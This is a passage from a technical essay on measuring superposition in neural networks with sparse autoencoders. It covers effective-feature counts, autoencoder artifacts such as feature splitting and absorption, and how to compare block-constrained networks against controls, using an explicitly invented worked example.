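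$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad x' = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. Training minimizes

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes activity, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each input from a few latents. Researchers hope each latent will match one of the network's features.

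We could simply count the latents that are ever active, but then a latent that fires once counts as much as one that fires constantly. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, weight latents by use instead. They give latent $i$ a share $p_i$ of all the activation in a sample of inputs and calculate

$$F = e^{H}, \quad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

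$F$ is the number of effective features, and $\psi$ is that number per neuron in a layer of $N$ neurons. Four latents with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one latent has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, $F$ is only 2.6. In one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents were active but $F$ was 5,600. (A figure in the same paper puts it at about 10,000.)

To validate the method, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 small ReLU autoencoders of the kind Elhage and colleagues used, with 20 features, five neurons and many levels of sparsity. They calculated $\psi$ from each model's weights, then again using only the activations, with a sparse autoencoder that had 40 latents. The correlation between the two was 0.94. This is good evidence that the method ranks networks correctly, but not that its values are accurate, since an estimate that was always double the true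 value would correlate perfectly. They recommend comparing networks under identical settings and not reading $F$ as a literal count.

A low $\psi$ also doesn't rule out superposition. The paper mentions a network with 1,000 features but only 50 effective ones, because most features are rarely active. If that network had 100 neurons, $\psi$ would be 0.5, which means no superposition by the paper's definition, even though 1,000 features in 100 dimensions must overlap. Rare features interfere least when they overlap, so a measure that discounts them can miss much of the superposition. It is safer to report the plain count of active latents alongside $F$.

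Shi and colleagues propose the packing degree, which is the largest number of overlapping features that a single decoder can recover to a chosen accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions. For two rare features stored in opposite directions in one dimension, the packing degree is 2 with a ReLU decoder and 0 with a linear one, unless we tolerate losing half of each feature's variance. This is closer to what we want to know, but it requires a list of the features, and they found no reported value for any trained network. A packing degree above 1 would demonstrate superposition, but failing to recover the features would not rule it out, because a better decoder might succeed.

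### How the autoencoder affects the count

The researcher's choice of dictionary size, or number of latents, affects the answer. *ELROND* (2026) trained autoencoders of six sizes on the same 50,000 gradients from an image generator. As the dictionary grew from 2,048 latents to 65,536, the number of active latents rose from 1,497 to 9,228, with no sign of leveling off. In a small network with 64 hidden neurons, Bereska and colleagues found that $F$ stopped growing with the dictionary only when the penalty on activity was strong enough.

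Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested what the extra latents do by moving latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones trained on the same layer. Some improved the reconstruction because they carried information the smaller autoencoder had missed. Others were finer versions or combinations of latents it already had. For example, given three colors and three shapes, an autoencoder can learn nine latents for the combinations, such as "blue square", instead of six for the individual features. Each input then activates one latent instead of two, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

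Splitting can happen even when there are no more features to find. Shi and colleagues describe data consisting of two clusters of points in 100 dimensions, where an autoencoder with 1,000 latents still has a lower training loss than the best one with two latents. According to *Feature Hedging* (2025), an autoencoder with too few latents instead merges correlated features.

The number of latents active at once also affects which features an autoencoder learns. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) used artificial data with about 11 active features per input. An autoencoder with 11 active latents learned the features exactly. One with 18 still learned many of them correctly, but in one with five, every latent was a mixture of features.

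A feature can also disappear into a more specific one. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues describe a latent in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B that responds to words starting with S but not to "short". A separate latent for "short" carries the first-letter information instead, which again saves one active latent. They found this absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

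Absorption can look like superposition. In Chanin and colleagues' toy model, the true features were at right angles, but the latent for the specific feature pointed along the sum of both. If both features contribute equally, the cosine between the two latents is 0.71, while the cosine between the true features is 0. Angles between latents are therefore poor evidence of overlap between features that tend to occur together.

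Even when an autoencoder has the right number of features, they can be the wrong ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, then gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and the correct number of active ones. One popular type reconstructed about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the features. Another type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common features. So autoencoders are worst at finding rare features, which are the most likely to be in superposition.

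Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a better count either. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that one type of autoencoder uses superposition noise to reconstruct activations more accurately without learning the true features.

### The matched comparison

Many of these errors affect networks both with and without blocks, so they partly cancel when we compare the two. For the comparison, we train several networks of each kind on the same data, with the same total number of dimensions. We need several because counts also vary with the random starting weights.

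We should compare the networks at equal loss. If the blocked networks end up with a higher loss, we can also compare them with earlier checkpoints of the unconstrained networks that had the same loss. In Bereska and colleagues' experiments, dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, cut the number of effective features by up to half, but it also lowered accuracy. Someone who looked only at the feature count might have concluded that dropout had removed superposition.

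Next, we estimate the number of features per dimension in each block. The autoencoder settings have to scale with the block's size. If we use 16,000 latents for the whole layer, with 40 active at a time, each of four equal blocks should get about 4,000 latents with 10 active. Leaving 40 active in every block would distort the result. We should also repeat the estimate with several dictionary sizes and check that the autoencoders explain a similar share of the variance in both networks. A difference that appears at only one dictionary size probably comes from the autoencoder.

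Measurements on 250 neurons aren't directly comparable to measurements on 1,000, so we need a control for block size. We can divide the unconstrained layer's neurons into random groups the size of the blocks and repeat the measurements on each group. Most features will probably be spread over all the groups, so each group's autoencoder may find many of the same features. If the trained blocks give the same results as the random groups, we have no evidence that the constraint separated anything.

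Korznikov and colleagues suggest another control, an autoencoder whose directions stay random throughout training. Theirs scored 0.87 on a standard interpretability test, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. If such an autoencoder shows the same difference between the blocked and unblocked networks, that difference doesn't depend on having found the right features.

The same measurements are necessary wherever the constraint doesn't apply, such as the residual stream before and after the layer, the attention layers, and the activations after any LayerNorm. Each place is best compared with the same place in the unconstrained network. Summing counts across layers can be misleading because one feature may appear in many of them.

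We should then check what the latents respond to across the whole range of activation strengths, since SoLU's strong activations were clear but were a poor guide to its weak ones. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found a pattern in the most strongly activating examples for 80% of a language model's coordinates, but also for 82% of random directions. We can test whether weak activations matter by setting them to zero and checking whether the loss rises.

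The examples should also include different words with the same meaning. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that 18 to 36% of learned latents mixed two senses of a word, such as "bank". Standard measures can count these latents as evidence of superposition when they are responding to the shared word.

Finding features that have gone missing is harder. Two separately trained networks have different axes, so we can't match their latents by direction, but we can match latents that fire on the same text. Some latents will have no match even if no features have been lost. When Leask and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same layer from different random starts, 6% of the latents in one had no close match in the other. Two unconstrained networks will probably differ more, and the number of unmatched latents between them is the right baseline.

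A crosscoder, a single autoencoder trained on both networks together, avoids the matching problem. But Shi and colleagues report that its training objective can itself produce latents that seem to belong to only one network. In one experiment, changing the penalty eliminated all of these latents.

For properties we can name, such as the language of a text, we can train a classifier to detect them in each network. A linear classifier may fail when the feature is present but overlaps others, so we should try a nonlinear one before concluding that the network dropped it. If we know the features' directions, we can calculate their capacities, but we should also check their lengths, because a nearly absent feature has a perfect capacity of 1 if its very short direction is at right angles to all the others. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) also warns about this, but its example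 relies on a formula that leaves out a normalization. Under the definition from Scherlis and colleagues, the capacity in that example would be almost zero.

The last step is to count features that appear in several blocks. If all four blocks contain the same feature, the total across four separate autoencoders will include it four times. One autoencoder trained on the whole layer may represent all the copies with a single latent. The difference between the two counts is a rough estimate of the duplication, which we can check by looking for latents in different blocks that fire on the same inputs.

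### An invented example

Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and an estimated 4,000 features. A second layer, which we leave unconstrained, has 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 different features. We divide the first layer into four blocks of 250 dimensions and retrain. The numbers in this example are invented, and we assume that the autoencoders count every feature correctly.

| Outcome | Features per block | Features per dimension | Features in the other layer | Total feature excess | Loss |
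|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No blocks | – | 4.0 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 3.00 |
| Relocation inside blocks | 1,000 | 4.0 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 3.00 |
| Same, with 400 features copied into every block | 1,300 | 5.2 | 2,000 | 5,200 | 3.00 |
| Movement to the other layer | 250 | 1.0 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 3.00 |
| Dropped features | 600 | 2.4 | 2,000 | 2,400 | 3.10 |

If the features moved to the other layer, the blocks could have one feature per dimension with no loss of performance. We can detect the overlap only by measuring the other layer, where the number of features per dimension has risen from 2 to 5. If the network drops features instead, the total excess falls by 40%, and we can identify the cause only from the higher loss and the missing features.

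Block constraints cannot remove superposition if all 4,000 features stay in the first layer. The capacity bound limits the average feature to a quarter of a dimension, with or without blocks. The constraint could at most improve how the space is used. If the capacities had added up to only 900 of the possible 1,000, for example, it could raise the average from 0.225 to 0.25.

Full removal would need spare dimensions elsewhere. Suppose the other layer had 5,000 dimensions in both networks but only 2,000 features before the split. If 3,000 more features then moved there, each of its 5,000 features could have its own dimension, and so could the 1,000 left in the blocks. The total excess would fall from 3,000 to zero. The feature counts and the loss would match the "movement" row of the table, so we can't tell removal from relocation without knowing how many dimensions the other layer has. We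 would also have to check that the features there were at right angles.

### When the count falls but the loss doesn't

A real comparison could easily give a more confusing result, such as a fall from 4,000 features to 2,400 with no visible change in loss. If the count is Bereska and colleagues' $F$, every feature may still be there. Suppose all 4,000 were equally active before the split, and afterwards 400 of them account for half of the activation, with the rest shared equally among the other 3,600. $F$ is then

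$$\sqrt{800 \times 7{,}200} = 2{,}400$$

The plain count of active latents would still be 4,000.

If the plain count falls too, the network may have dropped rare features that hardly affect the average loss. We can test this by measuring the loss only on texts where the missing features used to be active. Losing a feature that matters on one text in 10,000 could raise the loss on that text by a full unit but raise the average by only 0.0001.

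The autoencoder may also have changed how it divides the features. The original 4,000 could have included many split features, or the new autoencoders could be merging features that tend to occur together in a block. Trying larger dictionaries and a different number of active latents would help distinguish these cases. If the count recovers, the features were probably still there, although a large enough dictionary can also raise the count by splitting features. Classifiers for specific missing features are a better check because they don't depend on the dictionary.
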